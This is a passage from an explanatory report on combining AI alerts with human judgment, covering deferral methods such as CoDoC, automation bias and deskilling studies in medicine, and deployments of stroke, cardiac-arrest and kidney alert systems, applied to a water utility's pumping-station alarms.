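Asking is cheapest between about 3.7% and 45%. Below that range the software should stay silent, and above it a technician should leave at once. Madras and colleagues also describe two thresholds with a deferral zone between them.

The lower limit is above 1% because the cost rule assumed that a check always settles the question. For the same reason, if the risk is 2% after a denial, another look of the same quality isn't worthwhile, but a more conclusive one, such as a camera image, still is.

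Suppose 8 of the 20 faulty intervals and 5 fault-free ones score above 45%, while 10 faulty and 195 fault-free ones fall in the middle range. Under deferral, the software acts on the first group and the operator judges the second, catching 8 of its 10 faults. Together they catch 16 of the 20 faults (a sensitivity of 80%) and cause about 25 needless trips (a false-positive rate of 0.25%). The "both" rule caught 14.4 faults with 20 needless trips.

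Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together. They treat "defer to the expert" as one more answer the model can give, and reward it during training when the expert is right. A model of limited size can then concentrate on cases the expert finds hard. In a test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half of the ten categories, the joint system was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for a system whose two parts were trained separately and then compared by confidence.

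The advantage was smaller in a test based on real people's labels. A simulated average annotator was right 95.2% of the time, the separately trained system 95.1%, and the joint system 96.3%. The model in the joint system classified about half of the images itself, with 99.2% accuracy.

Joint training is risky at an unattended station, because a model that has learned to leave certain faults to the operator may handle them poorly when she doesn't answer. If she may miss one alert in ten, the utility needs a model that also works well without her. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, on offensive tweets, the false-positive rates for two groups of tweet authors differed by 0.23 for the model and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but by 0.45 for the separately trained combination. A combination can therefore do worse than either part in some cases, so a utility should check results by station as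 well as on average.

### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain the diagnostic software they buy. CoDoC, developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, adds deferral to a finished model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe how it works:

1. Engineers collect past cases with three pieces of information for each: the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.
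2. For each combination of opinion and diagnosis, CoDoC estimates how common each score is. It smooths these estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the result.
3. The hospital chooses how to trade sensitivity against specificity, which is the share of healthy people correctly cleared.
4. CoDoC calculates at which scores the clinician's decision is better than the model's, given that trade-off. This usually gives a zone of middling scores.
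5. For a new case inside the zone, a clinician reads the image without the model's help. Outside it, the model's answer stands.

The smoothing matters when data are scarce. With fewer than 1,000 past cases, CoDoC did better on new cases than a simple search for the best pair of thresholds. With large sets, the two worked about equally well.

CoDoC's best-known results come from breast screening in the UK, where two people read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. The test data covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had cancer. CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, and it cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although these specificities imply a reduction of about 20%.

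A second setting raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0% but lowered specificity from 96.1% to 95.1%. The researchers counted the lower specificity as no worse because they had decided to accept losses of up to five percentage points. When a condition is rare, though, even a one-point drop in specificity means many more false alarms. The second setting would find about 14 more cancers but call back roughly 250 more healthy women, which may well be a good trade-off.

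In one US dataset, CoDoC matched a single reader's sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, using about half as many readings. The sensitivity figure is based on only about 30 cancers.

The tuberculosis results are the most useful for deciding whether to defer at all. CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems that read chest X-rays in Bangladesh, but not the two strongest. Even when the researchers favoured CoDoC by allowing up to ten deferral zones and training it on the test cases, there was almost nothing to gain. Those two systems were so much better than the radiologists that no range of scores identified enough cases where a radiologist would help. A utility could run the same analysis on its own records before it pays for a night rota.

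All of this work used old records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call it "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. The clinicians had given their opinions without knowing about CoDoC, and they might behave differently if they received only the doubtful cases. Google funded the study and employed most of the researchers. If a pumping station's model gave a new type of fault a very low score, CoDoC would accept the lack of an alert, and no operator would check for the fault.

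The liver-scan system mentioned above, published in 2025, builds on CoDoC. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, while the model was better at recognising early scarring, and deferral depends on this kind of difference. The system reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74 to 92%.

### When the operator is busy or tired

These methods assume that the operator is always available and performs equally well all day. Recent work drops both assumptions. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), in 2024 Alves and colleagues assigned cases to several experts, using error rates estimated beforehand and a workload limit for each expert. The 2026 paper adds a queue and penalises both waiting and review, so whether to ask the operator depends on how many cases are already waiting.

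In the station example, if asking the operator also delays other alerts at a cost of 4, the deferral zone shrinks from 3.7–45% to about 8.5–34%. The software then sends technicians at a lower threshold and stays silent more often. This is the best use of a busy operator, but it means that more faults go unexamined during a storm.

Error rates estimated beforehand can go out of date, and a new operator has none. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns what each person or model is good at while assigning work, within long-run limits on how much each can take. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change over time. Learning how well someone handles a kind of fault requires sending them cases of it, so some cases go to people whose skill is not yet known. At a station where a miss can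 flood a street, those cases should also go to a second person.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy depend on how much work the person has already done. Its method uses both the current case and the accumulated workload, which it keeps between a lower and an upper limit. A case that would go to a fresh operator might stay with the model late in a shift. For instance, if the operator's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the top of the station's deferral zone would drop from 45% to about 29%. However, the method maximises the share of correct decisions, which is a poor goal when faults are rare, so a utility would have to substitute a goal based on its own costs.

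## What does an operator's experience add, and how is it kept?

The rules for combining judgements describe the operator by two rates, the share of faults she recognises (80%, for example) and the share of fault-free intervals she misjudges (10%, for example). Both depend on what she knows. Her experience is most useful when it covers something the model has no data on, or when it gives her reason to doubt the model's output.

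### What experience consists of

An operator's experience includes knowledge of a particular plant or patient. For example, they may know that pump 2 at Mill Lane has always drawn more current than its twin, and that the flow drops every August when a nearby school closes. A model fitted to records from many stations could flag either as a fault.

Operators also pick up signals that no sensor records, such as the sound of a worn bearing. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, give the example of a nurse who sees a patient growing paler while needing slightly more oxygen. They also mention small changes in a patient's mental state, which are easy to miss without knowing how the patient behaved the day before.

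Experienced people recognise patterns they have seen before, often without being able to say how. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses often notice through intuition, rather than routine measurements, that a patient is getting worse. Warnings based on intuition are easy to dismiss. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes how nurses struggle to justify a concern when the vital signs haven't changed and no prediction model has reached its threshold.

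One way around this is to ask operators for a number instead of a reason. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift. They found that the ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. A pumping-station app could similarly offer a "something seems wrong" button that doesn't require an explanation.

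An operator who works with a model long enough can also learn when it fails, for example that it sends false alerts after heavy rain, but only if somebody tells her how earlier alerts turned out.

Years in the job are a poor measure of an operator's experience. If each station has one blockage a month, an operator who looks after a single station sees 120 blockages in ten years, while a colleague who covers 50 stations sees as many in about ten weeks.

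### When people improve on the model

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

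The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The last column is a calculation of how often at least one of the two would be right if their errors were independent:

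| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, someone who always knew whether to believe the AI could have done much better than the AI alone. With the birds, people came close to that limit. With the hotel reviews, they were barely better than chance on their own, and they overrode the AI in the wrong cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but the meta-analysis doesn't test this directly.

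The pumping station seems more like the hotel review case because the operator, given the same readings as the model, recognises fewer faults and raises more false alarms. Letting her overrule the model based on those readings alone would probably do harm.

The meta-analysis provides little evidence about the fixed rules from the previous section. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their results were inconclusive. The results also varied widely between experiments.

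AI systems have become much stronger since mid-2023. If the pattern still holds, a person who has only the model's inputs will be less and less likely to improve on its output, and more of an operator's contribution will come from information the model doesn't have.

### Call workers and a faulty score

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had that kind of information. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that calculated a risk score from 1 to 20 from public records. A software fault then fed wrong values into the model, often zeros, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong.

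De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right, since more than half of the investigated calls whose score was too low led to the family receiving services, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls.

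Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. The tool flagged the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers sent 66% of all flagged calls for investigation, and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

The workers could catch errors because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. An operator who sees a flow reading of zero and a camera image of a running pump is in a similar position. But the study counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the model would have given with correct inputs. It therefore shows that people can catch errors caused by bad inputs, but not whether they can catch errors the model makes when its inputs are correct. Most of the errors were also small.

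De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had learned to do the job before the score existed. They ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well. They can't tell from their data, but the question matters to any utility that plans to replace its retiring operators.

### Wrong advice for novices and experts

Experiments with radiologists come closer to an answer, because they compare people with different amounts of experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

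| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the very experienced readers got more than half of those ratings wrong. A hospital that compared its radiologists while the software was working well might conclude that experience made almost no difference.

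The review cautions against applying these figures to practice. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves rather than taking them from a real product, and they also chose the high error rate of 12 in 40.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern for false alarms. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group had only about three readers, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could account for much of the difference.

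Wrong reassurance may do harm by changing where people look, because experience in recognising a pattern is of little use to someone who has hardly looked at it. In another mammography study, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers.

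Seniority doesn't reliably predict who will benefit from AI, so these studies don't give a utility good reason to rank its operators by it. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, from crowdworkers and students to doctors.

A more recent Norwegian trial found that software marking suspected polyps on the screen helped only the less experienced doctors. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Among the seven who had done fewer than 1,000 examinations, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. The six experienced doctors didn't improve (28.3% before and 26.7% with the software).

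The less experienced doctors also found such polyps more often in every phase of the trial, including before they had the software. They may have looked more carefully or overestimated the polyps' size. Their patients also differed somewhat from those of their experienced colleagues. The safest course for a utility is to measure how each operator answers when the model is right and when it is wrong.

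### Nurses' worry as a model input

Experience can also help before the machine sends an alert. The CONCERN early-warning system, developed at Columbia University and partner institutions, uses nurses' behaviour to predict which hospital patients will get worse. A worried nurse checks on a patient more often and records more than hospital policy requires. Doctors rarely read these extra notes. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that a nurse with a paper chart could put a coloured sheet at the front or circle a value in red, but electronic records offered nothing as visible.

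CONCERN makes nurses' worry about a patient visible without asking them to explain it. A model trained on about 217,000 hospital stays analyses the past 24 hours of the patient's record, including how often and at what times nurses made their assessments. Every hour, it estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate within the next 24 hours. The result appears in nurses' and doctors' patient lists as a green, yellow or red icon that doesn't interrupt them and that they can open to see the reasons.

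Rossetti and colleagues tested the system in 74 hospital units, randomly assigning half to show the icon. Across about 61,000 hospital stays, 0.55% of patients in the units with the icon died, compared with 0.95% in the other units. The average stay was about 15 hours shorter with the icon. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25% after adjustment, which may be a good sign if doctors were moving patients earlier. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* announced the trial's publication in Nature Medicine in April 2025.

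The 2024 preprint follows each patient only to the first bad event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there doesn't count as a death. The units with the icon had about 58 more unexpected transfers and 133 fewer deaths than expected from the rates in the other units. Even if all the extra transferred patients died, they would account for less than half of the reduction in deaths. The benefit is probably real, but the effect on all deaths in hospital could be smaller or larger than reported.

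The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' behaviour, because no unit received a similar icon based only on vital signs. NEJM Journal Watch notes that warning systems based on vital signs have had mixed results, which makes it plausible that the nurses' behaviour contributed.

A water utility could try the same idea by recording when operators open a station's readings without an alert. Suppose they do so in 10% of faulty intervals and 1% of fault-free ones. An unprompted look would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and, with no other evidence, would raise the risk of a fault from 0.2% to about 2%. The software should ignore looks that follow an alert. Otherwise, each alert would prompt a look that raised the risk estimate and seemed to confirm the alert.

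This only works while operators still look at stations unprompted and know what to look for, and a good model gives them less reason to keep looking or to maintain that knowledge.

### Does skill fade?

The best-known evidence that operators lose skill after working with AI comes from four Polish clinics. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks suspected polyps. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

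The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (p = 0.009). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study has no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible. In an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests workload. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and doctors find less when they are tired or hurried.

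It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. But they were so rare that the data can't rule out a drop of almost half.

The Norwegian trial found no such loss. Its experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had ever used the software and in 27.2% after they went back to working without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Most of that gain arose because the doctors who found the fewest polyps did very few examinations in the last phase, and almost none of it remained once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors.

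The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. They cite eye-tracking research in which people's eyes moved over less of the image while software was marking polyps. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their ability to recognise an adenoma but lost the habit of searching for one. The trials also counted different things, and the Norwegian one would have missed any decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm.

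The pumping station is more like the Polish clinics, because its model runs all year and the operator has to work without it on the night it fails.

If the Polish result is right, it also casts doubt on trials that report large benefits from AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors in a trial use AI for half their patients and do worse with the other half as a result, comparing the halves exaggerates the benefit. A fall of six percentage points in the half examined without AI would account for most of the 8.1-point difference.

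Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, argue that doctors who no longer have to search every frame for polyps can attend to other parts of the examination. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers say that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

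### Practice and feedback

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well people do with and without it. The audits are sensible, since combined figures would hide a decline like the one in Poland. The evidence for regular practice is weaker. In the Polish clinics' second period, 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) took place without AI. If AI caused the decline, that much unaided work didn't protect these doctors from it.

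One possible reason is that people working unaided don't find out what they missed. A doctor who overlooks a polyp usually finishes the examination believing there was none. Practice would probably work better if the software ran in the background and showed its findings afterwards. The blind look from the previous section gives the pumping station operator this kind of practice, because she records her own view before she sees the model's estimate.

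Operators also need to know how their decisions turned out. After a technician inspects the pump, the app should show the operator the result, even if she dismissed the alert. Mackworth's wartime experiments on long watches suggest that feedback also helps people stay attentive. But most of the feedback will be that there was no fault, and if all the true alerts in a month come from one blockage, the operator gets only one chance that month to learn what a blockage looks like.

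Airport security has the same problem, since hardly any bags contain a weapon. To give screeners regular practice, software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener has decided, a message reveals that it was a test. Screeners get immediate feedback, and their employer learns how often they miss a weapon.

The utility could send the operator a recording of an old blockage as if it were happening now. Two tests a month would triple the number of blockages she sees. They would also give the utility 24 answers a year, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 16 percentage points. That margin would be narrow enough to detect a large drop in her skill but not a small one. Pooling the answers of five operators would narrow it to about 7 points.

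Some tests should include a wrong estimate from the model, such as an old blockage with a predicted risk of 1%, because the mammography results suggest that differences in experience show up mainly when the advice is wrong. The app has to reveal that an alert is a test before any command reaches the pump or anyone gets into a car. The utility should suspend tests during storms and make clear that nobody will get into trouble for treating a test as real. Otherwise, an operator might decide at 02:00 that a real alert is probably another test.

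Before they start, new operators could work through old recordings without the model, so that they learn to read the raw data as the Allegheny call workers had. They may not need to. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

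Recordings can't test all of an operator's skills, because she can find out that they aren't live. A replay from a dry week won't match the weather on a rainy night, and if she phones a colleague at the station, she will hear that the pump is running normally. Planted cases therefore test how well she reads the data, which the model can also do, but not the calls and local knowledge that make her most useful. To practise those, she has to visit the station. A few times a year, on a dry day, she could run the pumps by hand for an hour with a technician beside her and learn what they sound like when nothing is wrong.

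## What happened where such systems were put to use?

In hospitals and ambulance services, alerts have often led people to act sooner, but researchers have found it much harder to show that patients did better as a result. This distinction also matters at a pumping station, where responding to an alert ten minutes sooner achieves little if the pump still fails.

### Stroke alerts in Houston

In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the large arteries that supply the brain. Doctors can remove it with a thin tube, usually inserted at the groin, in a procedure called thrombectomy. Patients do better the sooner the procedure begins, but first somebody has to notice the blockage on a scan and bring several teams together.

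In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues tested Viz.ai's software at four Houston-area hospitals. The software is meant to speed up both steps. It examines each scan of the brain's arteries in less than five minutes on average. If it detects a blockage, it sends a push notification to the stroke team's phones. The team can then view the scan and discuss the patient in a secure group chat in the same app.

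The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital started without the alerts and the hospitals then switched them on one after another, six weeks apart. Because some hospitals had the alerts while others were still waiting, researchers can separate the software's effect from improvements that happened everywhere at once. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had many trainees to prepare.

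Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, treatment began 11.2 minutes sooner with the software (95% confidence interval 4 to 18 minutes), after adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity. The typical wait had been 100 minutes. Adjusting for a general trend over time, which the main analysis didn't do, barely changed the estimate but widened the interval to between half a minute and 22 minutes. The software probably sped up treatment, though perhaps by less than 11 minutes.

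The trial did not show whether patients recovered better with the software in use. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with it could live independently, compared with 32% of the others. After adjustment, their odds of independence were 1.3 times as high, but the confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 4.0, so the result is consistent with both serious harm and great benefit. Any effect of 11 minutes on recovery would be small and hard to detect in 243 patients.

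Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but it is hard to believe that 11 minutes made so large a difference. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation, but noted that fewer of the later patients had a blockage in the internal carotid artery (13% against 21%), which earlier research links to a higher risk of death. They did not adjust the comparison of deaths for such differences.

Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also left out 158 patients who were transferred from other hospitals and 39 who had their stroke in hospital, so the result applies only to people who came in through the emergency department.

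### Detection or group messaging?

Each hospital switched on the alerts, the phone images and the group chat on the same day, so the trial can't show which of them saved the time. The software may have spotted blockages before a radiologist did. Or everyone may have heard at the same moment through the chat and prepared in parallel. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that people may have worked faster because others could now see how a case was progressing. The vendor's staff had also spent two days training people at each hospital shortly before the switch, which probably reminded everyone that speed mattered.

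To separate these explanations, some hospitals would have to use the chat and images without the alerts. Four hospitals were too few for that.

The software's accuracy limits how much automated detection could have contributed. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues, 2022) compared the software's results with specialist radiologists' reports for 3,851 patients in another US hospital network. The software found 172 of 220 blockages in the main arteries, a sensitivity of 78%, and raised 109 false alerts. Sensitivity fell to 61% when the count included a smaller branch, where about a fifth of the Houston patients had their blockage. If the software did no better in Houston, at least a fifth of the treated patients there had no alert, and any time saved on them must have come from the chat, the images or the extra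 attention.

The stroke software's precision was 61%, compared with 8% at the pumping station, even though its likelihood ratio was lower (about 26 against 45). Its precision was higher because doctors scan only people they already suspect of having a stroke, and about 1 in 17 of these patients had a blockage in a main artery.

### Bigger savings in weaker studies

Later studies of the same software report larger time savings. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 patients treated at one hospital before it introduced the software in July 2020 with 138 treated afterwards. *VALIDATE* (Devlin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared 76 hospitals that had the software with 90 that didn't, measuring how long a neurologist advising by video took to contact the specialist who performs thrombectomies.

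| Study | Comparison | Time measured from arrival | Median without | Median with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Four hospitals, switched on in turn | To start of treatment | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Akhter and colleagues | One hospital, before and after | To start of treatment | 109 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Devlin and colleagues | Hospitals with and without | To contact with the specialist | 89.5 minutes | 50 minutes |

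Devlin and colleagues also list earlier before-and-after studies at single hospitals, two of which found savings of 41 and 87 minutes. These figures are probably so large partly because hospitals are always trying to treat strokes faster, so the measured savings include improvements that were not due to the software.

Akhter and colleagues partly answer this objection. Waiting times at their hospital showed no clear trend before or after the switch but dropped sharply when it happened, so gradual improvement is an unlikely explanation. Another sudden change in mid-2020, a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, could still explain the drop, although the researchers know of no other major change to the hospital's stroke care. The share of stroke patients who received a thrombectomy also rose from 11% to 18%, so the patients treated before and after the switch may not be comparable.

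About half of the 34 minutes came after somebody had read the scan. The rest came either before the scan, when detection software can't help, or between the scan and its reading, when it can, but the study doesn't separate the two. Akhter and colleagues suggest that the app may have saved some of this time by telling all the teams at once that a suspected stroke patient had arrived, which would be a benefit of messaging rather than detection. They found no clear difference in the share of patients who died or went to a hospice (29% before, 26% after), and they had no data on recovery after 90 days. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Viz.ai, which had a stake in the result.

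Devlin and colleagues compared two groups of hospitals over the same four months, with the same remote neurologists, which avoids the problem of changes over time. But the hospitals differed: all the patients at comprehensive stroke centres, the most specialised kind of hospital, were in the group with the software. There was still a 33-minute gap among hospitals that can't perform thrombectomies, where the two groups were more alike. The study covers 14,116 emergency stroke consultations, but only 689 involved a suspected blockage, so the contact times are based on far fewer patients. Some of the researchers work for TeleSpecialists, the company that supplied the neurologists.

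Specialists agreed to treat 42% of the suspected blockages at hospitals with the software and 50% at the others. Devlin and colleagues suggest that better images on the phone helped specialists turn down patients who wouldn't have benefited, which would spare them a pointless transfer. Alternatively, the software's false alerts could have led neurologists to call about weaker cases. Without data on patient outcomes, nobody can tell which explanation is right, or whether specialists turned away people they should have treated.

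### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest during an emergency call can tell the caller how to start chest compressions before an ambulance arrives. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that analysed calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate of the risk of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

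For 16 months, a computer showed or hid each alert at random. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) when the alert was shown and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it was hidden (p = 0.15). Recognition took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 65% of calls with a visible alert and 62% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did not test whether the alerts improved survival.

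Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But an alert could help only with the arrests that the model flagged, and dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of those without an alert. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, the improvement would have been only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the trial's counts puts the effect of the alerts between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7, so they may have done some good.

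The alerts also gave dispatchers little new information, because the model analysed the same conversation they were hearing. On average, dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest 20 seconds after an alert they could see and 22 seconds after one hidden from them. They seem to have kept asking their own questions until the caller's answers convinced them.

The dispatchers had some reason for caution, since about 82% of the alerts were false. If they had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have raised the total number of urgent ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. Following every alert would be worthwhile if recognising one more arrest justifies 28 needless responses, which it may well do if the city has enough ambulances. Blomberg and colleagues say in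 hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

The trial's servers were too small for the work, a problem any utility could have, and the model missed a quarter of all calls. Dispatchers didn't know whether it was running during a given call, so when they got no alert, they couldn't tell whether the model had detected nothing suspicious or hadn't processed the call.

Results could also differ in another city. According to *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia*, which examined calls from 2016 onwards, dispatchers recognised 71% of cardiac arrests in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo when nobody had started resuscitation before the call. Alerts could therefore raise the recognition rate for these calls in Oslo by at most four percentage points.

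### Kidney alerts at the Royal Free

The Royal Free Hospital in London changed both its alerts for acute kidney injury and how staff responded to them. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up in blood tests as a rise in creatinine, a waste product. Doctors used to review their patients' blood results in batches at the end of the day, and laboratory staff phoned the ward about worrying ones. In 2017 the hospital introduced Streams, an iPhone app from the AI company DeepMind. The app checked every result immediately, using a fixed rule from the National Health Service rather than a model trained on past cases.

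Streams alerted the hospital's kidney specialists and, for more severe cases, a team of nurses who look after deteriorating patients. These 47 people shared six phones. In the app, they could see a patient's earlier results and medical history, decide how urgent the case was and tell colleagues what they had done. They then followed a treatment protocol, with a suggested limit of two hours for reviewing each case.

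Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, studied patients who arrived in the emergency department with a kidney injury. A specialist looked at half of the alerts within 11.5 minutes. In samples of patient notes, the share of injuries that staff failed to recognise fell from 12.4% to 3.3%. The median time before staff stopped or adjusted drugs that can damage the kidneys fell from 208 minutes to 145.

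But patients' kidneys were no more likely than before to recover by the time of discharge (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.87). *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) found the same for patients who developed a kidney injury while in hospital (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.58 to 1.71). Average costs per patient fell by £2,123, not counting the cost of the technology, though the interval runs from £222 to £4,024.

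One possible explanation is that creatinine rises only after the kidneys have been harmed, so even a fast alert comes late. The evaluation was also small, with 18 weeks of data after the optimised system went live. Among emergency patients, the estimated odds of dying within 30 days fell by 56%, but the interval runs from a fall of 81% to a rise of 1%, so the benefit could be large or nonexistent. Some of the researchers worked for DeepMind, but the results are not very favourable to the app.

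In *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)* (Connell, Black and colleagues, 2019), staff described benefits that the clinical figures don't capture. One kidney specialist thought having blood results on the phone saved at least a couple of hours a day. Another checked the alerts about once an hour, like email, instead of reacting to each one, and found them easy to manage. But some junior staff felt the app added to their workload, and others complained about "nonsense alerts".

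Some of the kidney specialists were also unsure who was responsible for a patient after an alert. The patient's own doctors remained in charge, but the specialists now knew about the problem and worried about it while treating their own patients. A button for accepting responsibility would help only if the hospital had first decided what the person who presses it has to do.

### Improvements that would have happened anyway

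The rate of cardiac arrests at the Royal Free fell by about 45% after the hospital introduced the Streams app (p < 0.001). But Connell and colleagues found no sign that the Royal Free had improved more than Barnet General Hospital, which belongs to the same organisation and didn't have the app. Barnet had its own programmes for sepsis and deteriorating patients, which may have hidden a real effect of Streams. Even so, the Royal Free's figures alone would have been misleading evidence of the app's success.

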